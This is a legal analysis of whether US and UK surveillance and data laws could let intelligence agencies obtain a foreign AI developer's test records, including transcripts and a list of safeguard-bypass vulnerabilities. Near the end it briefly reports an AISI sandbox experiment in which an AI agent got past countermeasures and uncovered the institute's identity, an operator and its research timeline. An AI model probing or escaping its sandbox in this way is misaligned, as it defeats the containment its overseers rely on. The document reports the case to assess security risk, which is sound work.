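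In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the power. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wants to act before the new Congress arrives because he expects it to insist on "a very different 702". Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that his Senate counterpart, Mark Warner, also favours renewal this year, while Senator Ron Wyden opposes it without major reforms. No vote had been reported by 4 December.

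Most of the public argument is about whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected material for Americans' communications. More than 25 civil society groups called for a warrant requirement in a letter on 12 November. The requirement would help an American developer if the agencies had collected its emails to a foreign tester, but it would not help a developer in Paris or Shanghai.

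Foreign developers should pay more attention to the definition of a service provider. Of two bills introduced before the lapse, H.R. 8035 would extend Section 702 unchanged, while S. 3893 would narrow the definition and add a warrant requirement. A narrower definition could remove most of the doubt about whether an evaluator can receive a directive. If Congress instead revives the 2024 wording through the defence bill, the doubt will continue beyond March.

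### What the agencies could still do without Section 702

If Congress does nothing, the agencies will have to return to individual FISA orders for surveillance they conduct inside the United States. An application must identify or describe the target, explain why the agency believes it is a foreign power or an agent of one, and describe the information sought. A Chinese ministry's laboratory would qualify as a foreign power because it is part of a foreign government. An independent company in Paris normally would not qualify as either, so the end of Section 702 would give it real protection against collection through American providers.

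A narrower rule lets the President, acting through the Attorney General, approve surveillance for up to a year without a court order. The surveillance must target channels used exclusively by foreign powers and have no substantial likelihood of picking up Americans' communications. An exchange between a developer and an American tester would therefore not qualify.

The FBI can also demand certain records in writing, without a judge's approval, by issuing a national security letter. It can use a letter to get a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records from an internet or telephone company, but not the contents of messages. In the example, these records might help confirm that the tester and the Paris company were in contact, but the FBI could not use a letter to get the transcripts or the vulnerabilities. The FBI can forbid the recipient to disclose the letter, although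 the recipient can ask a court to review the ban.

No comparable FISA order exists for a tester's ordinary business files. Congress let a broad power of that kind lapse in 2020, and the surviving version covers only businesses such as carriers, hotels, storage companies and vehicle rental firms. Prosecutors can still use a grand jury subpoena to demand documents from any company, but only for a criminal investigation. They can also seek stored data from a provider, including data held abroad, under rules separate from FISA.

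Most American intelligence collection outside the country relies on Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. The order governs what the agencies do by their own means, such as tapping foreign networks and breaking into computers. They need no approval from the surveillance court to monitor foreigners abroad this way, but the order does not give them power to compel a company to help.

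For a foreign developer, hacking by the National Security Agency may well be a larger risk than any order served on its tester. In 2014 *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported, from documents leaked by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had broken into Huawei's servers in Shenzhen. One aim was to learn enough about Huawei's equipment to exploit it in other countries. Technical details of an AI model's weaknesses could help the agency exploit the model in the same way. Refusing an American tester would remove one copy of those details, but the agency could still look for the originals on the developer's own network.

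### The Schrems cases and their limits

European courts have twice cited American surveillance in striking down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. These cases are the main precedent for blocking a transfer on this ground, and a European developer's lawyers are likely to raise them when an American tester asks for access.

Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, complained in 2013 that Facebook's Irish company was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could read it. EU law allows personal data to move freely to a country outside the Union only if that country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. In 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down Safe Harbour, the arrangement under which the European Commission had declared American protection adequate.

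The Commission replaced it with Privacy Shield, which the court annulled in July 2020 in *Schrems II*. This time the judges examined Section 702 and Executive Order 12333 directly. They found that neither limited surveillance to what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge that surveillance before an independent tribunal. Companies could keep using standard contract terms approved by the Commission, but they had to check whether the recipient could honour those terms under its own country's law.

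The ruling led the Irish data protection regulator to fine Facebook's owner, Meta, 1.2 billion euros in May 2023 for continuing to send users' data to the United States under such contracts. The regulator had not shown that an American agency had read any particular user's data.

President Biden tried to meet the court's objections in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086, which required surveillance to be proportionate and created a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints from abroad. The Commission approved a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025, finding that the Data Protection Review Court was independent enough and that its power to review bulk collection afterwards was sufficient. The judges assessed the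 framework as it stood in July 2023, so they did not rule on the Trump administration's later changes to the bodies that oversee surveillance. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025.

The 2025 ruling weakens the claim that EU law treats every American recipient as unsafe. It does not establish whether a developer's model secrets would be safe in the United States, because the cases concern individuals' rights to privacy, data protection and a judicial remedy. A list of 12 ways around a model's safeguards is not information about a person, so the developer may lawfully send it to California or refuse to, however strong or weak American privacy law is.

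The remedies do not match the harm either. The Data Protection Review Court can order an agency to delete personal data it collected unlawfully, which is of some use to the person concerned. But only individuals can bring complaints, so the developer could not bring one about its vulnerabilities. Even if it could, and the agency deleted the data a year later, the agency would long since have learned how the vulnerabilities worked.

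Proportionality protects an ordinary Facebook user because the state rarely has a good reason to read that person's messages, but a government could argue much more convincingly that it needs to know whether a foreign model can break into power stations. Executive Order 14086 made a similar distinction for commercial secrets. It banned collecting them to give American companies a competitive advantage, but allowed collecting them to protect the national security of the United States or its allies. A French developer could cite the ban if it feared that its methods would end up with an American rival, but the national security provision would probably cover the 12 vulnerabilities.

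A test record can still contain personal data, for example if the model produced real people's addresses in some of the 5,000 transcripts. The developer would then need a lawful basis for transferring those transcripts, such as the tester's participation in the Data Privacy Framework. Removing the addresses might remove that need, but the file would still contain all its technical secrets.

Part of the European approach is also useful for protecting model secrets. After *Schrems II*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised companies on technical protections for transfers. It accepted strong encryption for data that an American company only stores, provided the keys remain in Europe. But it could not identify an effective technical measure for cases where the company must read the data to do its job and the surveillance law applies in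 practice. An evaluator has to read the model's answers, so it falls into the second category. The French developer can encrypt the stored copies, but it has to limit what it sends to protect what the evaluator reads.

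## US law: the CLOUD Act and data held outside the country

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand files that a cloud company controls, even when the company stores them in another country. The Act is part of criminal procedure, so investigators must suspect a crime, which Section 702 does not require. It adds little risk for an American developer, because prosecutors could subpoena the developer for the same information. It matters more to a foreign developer whose tester is also abroad but stores files with an American company.

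### The Microsoft Ireland case

In 2013 the US government served a warrant at Microsoft's headquarters in Washington state for an email account it suspected was being used for drug trafficking. The government had obtained the warrant under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which governs access to data held by communications and storage companies. Microsoft challenged the warrant because the emails were in Ireland, where it argued American law did not apply (Howe, 2018, *Justices officially declare Microsoft email case moot*).

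A federal appeals court in New York ruled for Microsoft in July 2016. It was the first court to read the 1986 Act that way, and many other American courts disagreed, according to *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), a U.S. Department of Justice white paper on the CLOUD Act. Some companies then refused to produce data stored abroad even when the crime took place in the United States and involved American citizens.

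The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March, before the justices ruled. In April the Court declared the case moot and threw out the 2016 decision. The Act added 18 U.S.C. § 2713, which requires a provider to preserve or disclose communications and customer records within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

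### Possession, custody or control

Congress did not define "possession, custody, or control", but American courts have long applied the same phrase to documents in civil lawsuits. Possession means physically holding the material, and custody means looking after it, even for someone else. Control is the broadest of the three. Most federal courts define it as a legal right to obtain the material on demand, but some, including those in New York, ask only whether the company could obtain it in practice.

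The Justice Department reads Section 2713 similarly, borrowing a definition from the explanatory report to the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. Under that definition, a company controls data abroad if it can "freely control production" of the data from within the country making the demand. The department adds that who owns the data makes no difference. Even if all 5,000 transcripts remain the developer's property under an access agreement, the tester's cloud host would still have to produce them.

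An American cloud company clearly controls the data it keeps in its own data centre near Paris. Its control is less certain if a French subsidiary runs the data centre. *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, a paper by the law firm CMS, says that a European company with an American parent is still subject to the Act, but the Justice Department says only that the parent's control over a subsidiary's data depends on the facts. A parent that can order its subsidiary to send the files will find it hard to deny control, so a developer should not rely on the subsidiary's French registration. Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026) concludes from Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate in June 2025 that American providers cannot promise to keep data beyond the reach of US legal process.

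### What the Act requires of prosecutors

The CLOUD Act changed neither the standard that investigators must meet nor the procedure they must follow, so they need the same legal process for data stored abroad as for data stored in the United States. For this reason, Daskal (2026), in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act*, rejects some critics' description of the Act as a new surveillance power. The Justice Department goes further and says that the Act merely clarified existing law. That slightly understates the change, since the 2016 ruling had put foreign-stored data out of reach in some American courts.

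Section 2703 of the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, sets the rules for that process. With a subpoena, prosecutors can get a customer's name, address, connection times and payment details. For fuller account records, they need a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. For the contents of files and messages, they normally obtain a warrant. A judge must first find probable cause to believe the account contains evidence of a particular crime, and the warrant must describe what investigators may look for.

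The statute itself requires a warrant only for messages that a communications service has stored for 180 days or less. For older messages, and for files that a cloud company stores for a customer, the government can instead use a subpoena or court order if it notifies the customer, though it can sometimes delay the notice. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email regardless of its age, and the Justice Department has generally sought one since. A French tester with no American presence might be unable to rely on that ruling, because the Supreme Court has mostly denied constitutional protection to foreigners abroad.

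Investigators can also ask a provider, without a judge's approval, to preserve an account for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they apply for an order. So even if a developer makes the tester delete its files when the test ends, the host may still have a copy.

The US government now cites these safeguards to defend the Act abroad. On 23 November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats a cable telling them to stress judicial review and Justice Department oversight and to reject comparisons with Chinese data laws, according to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026). The diplomats have until 19 December to raise the matter with foreign officials, according to International Business Times' *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback* (2026).

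The contrast with China is fair on the main point, because an American judge has to approve a warrant while a Chinese security organ can approve its own demand for data. The cable's claim that Chinese law allows no appeal is overstated, since a company there can at least sue over some penalties. American safeguards also make prosecutors unlikely to use the Act simply to study a foreign model.

### Whether an evaluator is a provider

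Section 2713 covers only messaging services and companies that offer storage or processing to the public, both of which Section 702's older definition also included. The Justice Department gives email, mobile phone, social media and cloud storage companies as examples. It says a business does not qualify merely because it has some interaction with the internet.

An ordinary evaluator is therefore probably not a provider, for the same reasons as under that older definition. Even if running its own email system made it a provider for its staff's messages, its research files would not all become customer communications. The broader category that Congress added to Section 702 in 2024 does not apply here.

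An evaluator with a public platform for testing models is more likely to be a provider, and Section 2713 would then probably cover its customers' files. Who counts as a provider is not precisely defined. Stephanie Pell, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, has proposed defining "processing services" to suit modern computing, but Congress has not yet done so.

The provider must also be subject to American jurisdiction. CMS says that a European company selling to customers in the United States "would still be caught", but the Justice Department describes a narrower test. An American court would consider how far the company had deliberately directed its business at the United States, for example by advertising there. An evaluator in Paris with one American client has a much better argument against jurisdiction than one that runs a sales campaign in San Francisco.

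### An order to the host or a subpoena to the tester

For most testers, whether they count as providers matters less than where they keep their files and whether they have an American office. Prosecutors can serve a warrant on a tester's cloud host, which is undoubtedly a provider, without proving that the tester is one or suspecting it of wrongdoing. They only need to show that the tester's account probably contains evidence of a crime, whoever committed it.

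Under Justice Department guidance, prosecutors should approach a business customer rather than its host if that is practical and would not compromise the investigation. This lets a tester that American courts can reach negotiate over what to produce. It may do little for a foreign tester with no American office, since prosecutors may find the host much easier to approach. The guidance is only policy, and Daskal wants Congress to make it law.

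The host may tell the tester about a warrant unless a judge forbids it. A judge can forbid this if, for example, notice might lead someone to destroy evidence or would seriously jeopardise the investigation. Department policy generally limits such orders to one year, but in that time the developer might release the model without knowing that anyone else had the 12 vulnerabilities. A proposal published by Lawfare in 2026 would let the host notify a trusted representative, who could contest the demand while keeping it secret from the customer.

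Published figures suggest that such orders are rare. Microsoft's report for the second half of 2024, cited by CMS, says the company received 173 law enforcement requests worldwide for business customers' cloud data. In that period, Microsoft gave American authorities content belonging to five non-American business customers whose data was outside the United States, none of them in the EU or the European Free Trade Association. Amazon reports that it has made no such disclosure from Amazon Web Services since it began counting in 2020. These numbers make a warrant for a European tester's files improbable, though few of the customers involved would have held anything as sensitive as unpatched flaws in an AI model.

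If a tester has an American office, prosecutors can serve a grand jury subpoena on that office for documents the tester controls, including documents in Paris. They do not need the CLOUD Act to do this, and a judge does not have to approve the subpoena in advance, although the tester can ask a court to cancel or narrow it. In 1984 an appeals court upheld fines of about $1.8 million against the Bank of Nova Scotia, which had been slow to produce records from its Caribbean branches after prosecutors served a subpoena on its Miami office. The bank had argued that local secrecy law prevented it from complying.

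If the tester's American office is a branch, the subpoena binds the whole company. If it is a separate subsidiary, prosecutors must show that it controls its parent's files, which would be easy if staff in Boston could open the Paris file store. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring the tester to deny its American staff access to the test record.

Storing data outside a country does not rule out the risk that a court there will order its disclosure. In September 2025, an Ontario judge ordered the Canadian subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French cloud company, to produce customer account data from servers in France, Britain and Australia. The subsidiary had argued that it had no access to the data and that disclosure would break French law. OVHcloud has asked a higher court to review the order.

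A subpoena has one advantage for the developer. Federal grand jury rules do not normally require the company that receives it to keep it secret, so the tester could usually warn the developer, as its access agreement promises. The developer could then patch the 12 vulnerabilities before the tester's deadline for handing them over.

### Conflicts with foreign law and the UK agreement

A provider can ask the court to cancel or modify a warrant if obeying it would break another country's law and the customer is neither an American nor a US resident. Section 2703 gives the provider 14 days to file the motion. During the challenge, it normally has to preserve the data but does not have to hand it over. The judge weighs the interests of both governments, the penalties the provider might face abroad, the importance of the data to the investigation and whether there are other ways to get it.

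A provider can file this motion only if the foreign country has a data access agreement with the United States and gives providers similar rights under its own law. Only Britain and Australia have agreements. Talks with the EU and Canada have stalled, according to Daskal, so a provider hosting data for a tester in Paris could not use the motion. It could still rely on comity, an older doctrine under which American courts take account of foreign law. The CLOUD Act expressly preserves that doctrine, but CMS knows of no cloud provider that has yet had to test it in court against such a demand.

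The host might object to a US order by citing a 1968 French statute that forbids people to supply commercial or technical documents as evidence for foreign proceedings outside treaty channels. A list of model vulnerabilities is technical information. But the US Supreme Court held in a 1987 civil case that the statute did not stop American courts from ordering French companies to produce documents. The host would have to convince a judge that it faced a serious risk of punishment in France.

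The UK agreement, in force since 3 October 2022, puts a tester in London in a somewhat better position. If British law gives providers the reciprocal rights that Section 2703 requires, the tester's American host can file the statutory motion. The host may also tell the designated British authority that the warrant exists, even if a judge has forbidden it to tell the tester. Orders that American authorities issue under the agreement may not target people in Britain. However, the Justice Department says that both governments may still use their ordinary powers outside the agreement, so American authorities may still be able to obtain the London tester's files.

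CSIS's *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements* explains that the agreement's main purpose is to let each country's investigators send orders directly to companies in the other. Previously they had to go through a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government asks another to collect evidence, which could take many months. British police investigating a serious crime can now send an order to an American cloud company for a French tester's files. The order must identify a particular person or account and be subject to independent review, and it may not target Americans or anyone in the United States.

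If the French tester moved its files to a British host, the agreement would also remove British legal obstacles to the host complying with an American order, but it would not by itself give American courts jurisdiction over the host. A developer worried about American demands should therefore ask whether a British host does business in the United States before treating it as a safer choice.

### A tester in Paris with an American cloud

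Suppose the developer is in Stockholm and the tester is a Paris company with no American office. The tester stores the standard record (5,000 transcripts, 12 vulnerabilities and one safety document) with an American cloud company, in a data centre near Paris. After the model's release, a criminal uses one of the vulnerabilities to produce malicious code and attacks a hospital in Ohio with it. The FBI suspects that the method leaked from the tester and persuades a judge that the cloud account probably contains evidence of how it leaked.

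What the host must produce depends on the type of order and on who holds the encryption keys:

| Order served on the host | Host holds the keys | Only the tester holds the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena for customer details | Name, address, connection times, payment details | The same |
| Court order for account records | The details above and fuller records of account activity | The same |
| Warrant for contents | All the files in readable form | Scrambled files |

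If the host holds the encryption keys, the warrant could give the FBI the entire record. The warrant should limit the search to evidence about the leak, but federal rules allow agents to copy electronic files first and sort through them later. The FBI might therefore hold all 5,000 transcripts even though it may look for only a few. Neither the data centre's location nor the tester's non-disclosure agreement with the developer would protect the tester.

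If the tester encrypted the files before uploading them and kept the only keys, the host could supply nothing readable except account records and any file names the tester had left unencrypted. The Justice Department confirms the CLOUD Act gives it no new authority to make providers decrypt data. CMS thinks a host without the key probably could not be obliged to share the data at all, because it could not tell which files were relevant. A developer could not safely rely on that, since Section 2713 makes no exception for unreadable files. The FBI could keep the encrypted copy and read it if it later obtained the key.

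The tester must be the only one with the keys. Cloud companies sell a service called "bring your own key", in which the customer supplies the key but the company's systems may still use it to open files. If the tester searches or analyses its transcripts on the host's machines, those machines usually have to decrypt them first. Encrypting and decrypting only on the tester's own computers gives stronger protection, because the host then has nothing useful to hand over, but it makes the cloud less convenient.

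The FBI would then have to ask for help under the mutual legal assistance treaty from the French authorities, who would apply French law. The process could easily take long enough for the developer to fix the remaining 11 vulnerabilities, provided it knew that one had leaked. If the tester had a branch in Boston, the FBI could avoid that delay by serving a subpoena there. Encryption would no longer protect the files, because the tester could open them and would have to produce readable copies.

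## UK law: the Investigatory Powers Act and a tester inside government

Two statutes matter most to a developer considering a British tester. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, which governs how the state obtains information through surveillance, is the main concern with a private tester. UK AISI is already part of the state, so the bigger concern with it is a provision in the *Counter-Terrorism Act 2008* that lets anyone pass information to the intelligence services, even if they had promised to keep it confidential.

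### Surveillance warrants

An interception warrant allows an agency to read messages in transit or stored on a communications system, and an equipment interference warrant allows it to break into computers and copy what they hold.

Suppose a private evaluator in London holds the standard test record. An agency could intercept the prompts and answers as they passed between London and the developer's servers, because the Act counts signals between a person and a machine as communications. If the connection was encrypted, the agency would get more by hacking the evaluator's laptops. It could copy the whole record that way, and the files would be readable if staff had them open at the time.

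An intelligence agency can seek these warrants to protect national security, to prevent or detect serious crime, or to protect the country's economic well-being where national security is also at stake. It does not have to suspect the evaluator of anything. A minister must find the warrant necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve it. In urgent cases the commissioner can review the warrant up to three working days after it is issued.

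The commissioners review whether the minister's decision was lawful and reasonable, but do not remake it. This still gives more protection than Section 702 did, because the American court never approved individual targets. But a commissioner would find it hard to fault a minister who wanted to know how criminals could use a foreign model to attack British power stations.

MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, can also obtain bulk warrants, which do not name targets and allow large-scale collection aimed mainly at people outside the British Islands. Staff may examine the material only for purposes that ministers have approved, and they generally need a further warrant to pick out the messages of someone known to be in Britain. An engineer in Stockholm who emails the London evaluator therefore has less protection than the evaluator, much as under Section 702.

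The developer would probably not hear about any of this. A company that helps carry out an interception warrant commits a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, if it reveals the warrant without permission. If an agency hacked the evaluator directly, the evaluator would not know either.

### Which companies must assist

An agency can target anyone with a warrant, but the strongest duties to assist fall on "telecommunications operators". The government's *Communications data code of practice* defines an operator as a person who does either of the following:

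- offers or provides a telecommunications service to people in the UK
- controls or provides a telecommunication system that is at least partly in the UK, or controlled from it

An email company or cloud host easily qualifies as a telecommunications operator, because the Act treats storing communications as a telecommunications service. The evaluator may qualify too, because the second part of the definition is not limited to public systems. Read literally, it covers a company that runs its own office network in London.

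The regulations that list operators' possible obligations exempt businesses that provide such a service only as part of banking, insurance or other financial services. That exemption would hardly be necessary if the definition covered only telephone and internet companies. There is no similar exemption for research or testing.

The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* widened the definition further, to include a person who controls a system entirely outside Britain if somebody else uses that system to serve people in Britain. An American company could fall under this wording if its British subsidiary sold a messaging service that ran on the parent's servers. The code predates the change, so a developer cannot safely rely on its statement that a company with no British equipment or customers does not have these duties.

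A developer that sells a chatbot to British users may itself be a telecommunications operator under the Act, because its service stores their conversations. If so, refusing access to a London tester would not change the developer's own obligations.

### Two kinds of notice

A minister can give operators two kinds of standing order, with a commissioner's approval. A national security notice requires an operator in the UK to take specified steps in the interests of national security, which can include providing services to help an intelligence agency. Part 9 of the Act makes whatever the notice requires lawful for all purposes, so an operator would not be liable if it broke a non-disclosure agreement by obeying it.

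A national security notice is the nearest British equivalent to the active assistance that worries people about Chinese law. If a London evaluator counted as a telecommunications operator and still had a working login, a notice might oblige it to run new tests for GCHQ. However, ministers cannot use a notice mainly to do something that requires a warrant, so they could not use one just to avoid getting a warrant for the evaluator's files.

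A technical capability notice requires an operator to maintain the ability to assist with surveillance, so that it can comply with a warrant or other authorisation. An agency still needs one of these to obtain anyone's data.

Before giving either kind of notice, the minister must consult the company and consider the likely benefits, the number of users, the cost and whether compliance is technically feasible. These factors make a notice to a small evaluator unlikely, because the government would gain little from a permanent capability in a company with a few dozen staff. The company must obey a notice but can ask for a review. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the company and its staff must not reveal that the notice exists unless the minister permits it.

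Under the 2024 amendments, a notice expires after two years unless the government renews it or adds requirements. While a notice is under review, the company must not make changes that would reduce its ability to assist. The amendments also created a separate notice that requires a company to tell the government in advance about certain technical changes. Together, the amendments make it harder for a company to introduce stronger encryption before the government can respond.

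A technical capability notice can require an operator to remove encryption "applied by or on behalf of that operator". A British cloud host might therefore have to decrypt files that it had encrypted itself. This wording would not cover files that the evaluator encrypted before uploading them.

Keeping the only keys would not protect the evaluator from the UK authorities, just as it would not protect it from an American subpoena. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, once the authorities lawfully hold encrypted material, they can order anyone who has the key to unlock it, usually with a judge's permission. Refusal is punishable by up to two years in prison, or five in a national security case.

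### The Apple dispute

Ministers have used a technical capability notice against Apple, and the resulting case has revealed a good deal about how the secrecy around these notices works. Apple offered an optional feature, Advanced Data Protection, that kept encryption keys on users' own devices, so Apple could not read the iCloud files of users who turned it on, even under a lawful order.

*The Washington Post* reported in February 2025 that Britain had ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted iCloud data. That month, Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection, its optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud, from British users. Martin (2026) wrote in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the withdrawal appeared to be compliance, although the details of the notice are not public. A London tester that relied on the feature would have lost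 it without an official explanation.

Apple challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the claim secret. In April 2025 the tribunal decided that the names of the parties and the power in dispute could be made public. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* describes a parallel complaint that the campaign group brought with the rights organisation Liberty and two other claimants.

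The government then argued that it should not have to confirm or deny that Apple had received a notice. The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), heard that argument over three sessions in September 2026. The first was public, the second excluded the campaign groups, and the third excluded Apple as well, with a lawyer instructed by the tribunal arguing for the absent parties.

On 19 November the tribunal ruled that the existence of the notice could be public. According to *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026), it held that the government had failed to show that confirming the notice's existence would damage national security. The judges inferred that officials had authorised briefings to the press and noted that the government had let Apple brief the US administration.

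The ruling gives a model developer only limited reassurance. The government's argument for secrecy failed because newspapers and American politicians had discussed the notice for almost two years. An order to a little-known evaluator would attract far less attention, so the government could argue more credibly that confirming the order would reveal something new.

The Act gives a foreign government no formal right to object to a notice, so the United States applied diplomatic pressure. President Trump compared the British demand to something one hears about in China. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, ordered a legal review and announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' protected data.

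The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that Britain had issued a new order in September. The order reportedly covered only British users, and two senior British figures told the newspaper that Washington was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw it. American pressure seems to have protected Americans' data without removing Britain's power to issue such orders. An American developer could hope for similar support if a British notice threatened its secrets, but a Swedish developer's government would have less diplomatic influence.

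Even Apple needed British permission to discuss the matter with its own government. According to Carmichael and colleagues, two members of Congress wrote to the tribunal that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but had forbidden it to give Congress further detail. So a developer cannot assume that a tester under a notice would be free to ask for help.

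The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after what it called a change of circumstances, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. The government says the notice only requires Apple to keep its ability to help police and intelligence agencies, as it had done for years.

### A tester that is already part of the state

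AISI's files can reach another part of government without any of these warrants or notices. The UK government set up the institute inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but responsibility for it has since moved to the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced the move in July, along with the transfer of the department's functions elsewhere. The Cabinet Office has long housed the staff who coordinate national security policy and assess intelligence for ministers. A developer that agreed to share secrets with a science department in 2025 would now be sharing them with an organisation much closer to the intelligence agencies.

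No statute created AISI, so it has no confidentiality law of its own like the one that binds British tax officials. It also has no legal power to demand models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. A developer that dislikes how AISI handles its information can therefore stop providing access, which gives AISI a strong practical reason to be careful.

Section 19 of the *Counter-Terrorism Act 2008* is an information gateway that permits, but does not require, any person to give information to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ to help the service carry out any of its functions. The disclosure does not breach a duty of confidence or "any other restriction on the disclosure of information (however imposed)". That wording is broad enough to cover a non-disclosure agreement.

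If an AISI official gave GCHQ the 12 vulnerabilities, the developer could not successfully sue for breach of confidence in Britain as long as the disclosure fell within section 19. No minister or judge would have to approve the transfer. Under HMRC's *Information Disclosure Guide*, for example, tax officials can disclose information through the gateway once the agency gives a "basic explanation" of why it needs the information. AISI may apply stricter internal rules, but section 19 does not require any.

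The gateway does not authorise disclosures that break data protection law. That restriction might protect people named in the transcripts but would do little to protect a technical document. The gateway also does not override the surveillance rules in the 2016 Act, so a cloud host could not use it to give GCHQ its customers' messages without a warrant. The agencies' own statutes also allow them to obtain only the information they need for their functions.

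Those functions are broad, and section 19 lets an agency use information it obtained for one of them for another. This matters particularly for GCHQ, which both protects British computer systems, through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and breaks into foreign systems to gather intelligence. If AISI told the NCSC about a safeguard flaw so that it could warn hospitals, the Act would let GCHQ use the same information for intelligence work. GCHQ could also pass it to a foreign partner, such as the US National Security Agency, if doing so served GCHQ's functions.

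GCHQ has said since 2018 that it normally tells suppliers about software flaws it discovers, although it keeps some secret for intelligence use. It is unclear whether that policy would cover a way around an AI model's safeguards. The risk of GCHQ keeping such a flaw secret is smaller if AISI reports it to the developer immediately.

### AISI's links with the agencies

AISI works openly with the intelligence agencies. The UK government argued in AISI's founding paper that only governments could run evaluations related to national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon, testers need to know which details are secret and which are in textbooks. An agency can provide that knowledge without seeing the whole test record, but its experts may have to read some of the model's answers.

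The AI Security Institute recruited Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, and Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser, to its external advisory board. The institute says Adam Beaumont, its interim director earlier in 2026, was previously GCHQ's chief AI officer. He no longer leads the institute, and De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as its directors in late November.

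AISI also works directly with the NCSC, and the two bodies have published joint work on how defenders can use advanced AI. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* that they were also examining how Britain should respond to incidents involving AI agents, which can carry out complex tasks with little supervision. AI Now, an American research institute, took AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of AI.

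These links make it plausible that the agencies hear about important test results, but they do not show that AISI has given an agency a developer's confidential document or details of an unpatched flaw. Advisory board members do not normally see case files, and joint work on defence can rely on general findings. A developer can reasonably assume that GCHQ will learn what a model can do, but should ask AISI whether GCHQ will also see how the safeguards work.

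### What protects the developer

The main protection ought to be the developer's agreement with the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government has published general memoranda of understanding with several AI companies, and AISI has announced an expanded research memorandum with Google DeepMind. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary and not legally binding. Neither AISI nor the developers appear to have published the detailed terms for handling test records, so outsiders cannot tell whether AISI promises to keep records from GCHQ or to delete them after a test.

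A promise not to share may have little legal force against section 19, but other terms could be useful. A promise to notify the developer of any transfer does not restrict disclosure, so the gateway probably does not override it, though secrecy rules might prevent AISI from keeping that promise in a particular case. A promise to delete transcripts within 30 days would be more reliable, since AISI cannot share transcripts it has deleted.

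As a public body, AISI also has to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, but with strong exemptions. It can refuse to release trade secrets, commercially damaging information or material kept secret to protect national security, although it usually has to weigh the reasons for withholding them against the public interest in releasing them. Information that another person gave it in confidence has firmer protection.

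The exemption for confidential information covers material obtained from someone else, so it would apply more clearly to the developer's safety document than to the 12 vulnerabilities, which AISI discovered itself. AISI would probably rely on the commercial and national security exemptions to withhold the vulnerabilities. A journalist is therefore unlikely to get the test record, but these exemptions concern requests from the public and do not stop officials from sharing the record within government.

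Official secrecy law works similarly. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a civil servant can go to prison for certain damaging disclosures, including some that would help people commit crimes. Leaking a working method for producing attack code might qualify, but leaking a commercial secret might not if it has no effect on crime, defence or another protected interest. An official who gives information to GCHQ as part of the job has lawful authority and commits no offence.

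The National Security Act 2023 goes further, with up to 14 years in prison for anyone who obtains or discloses a trade secret on behalf of a foreign power, whether they work for AISI or a private evaluator. This may deter an employee from selling the safety document to another country, but it does not restrict the British agencies.

Less is known about the technical security of the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its job advertisements have required basic vetting and have favoured candidates eligible for a higher level of clearance. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to contain it. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, identified one of the agent's operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. No outsider had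 broken in, and publishing the result suggests that AISI takes such problems seriously. A developer would still have reason to ask whether a rival's model tested on the same platform could find traces of the developer's own test.

### AISI and a private London evaluator

Cavanaugh and Camilleri name Apollo Research and Faculty AI among the firms in Britain's growing private testing industry. If such a firm held the same record as AISI, its legal position would differ from AISI's mainly when the holder did not want to share the record.

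| Situation | UK AISI | Private London evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| The holder wants to give the record to GCHQ | Section 19 permits it | Section 19 permits it |
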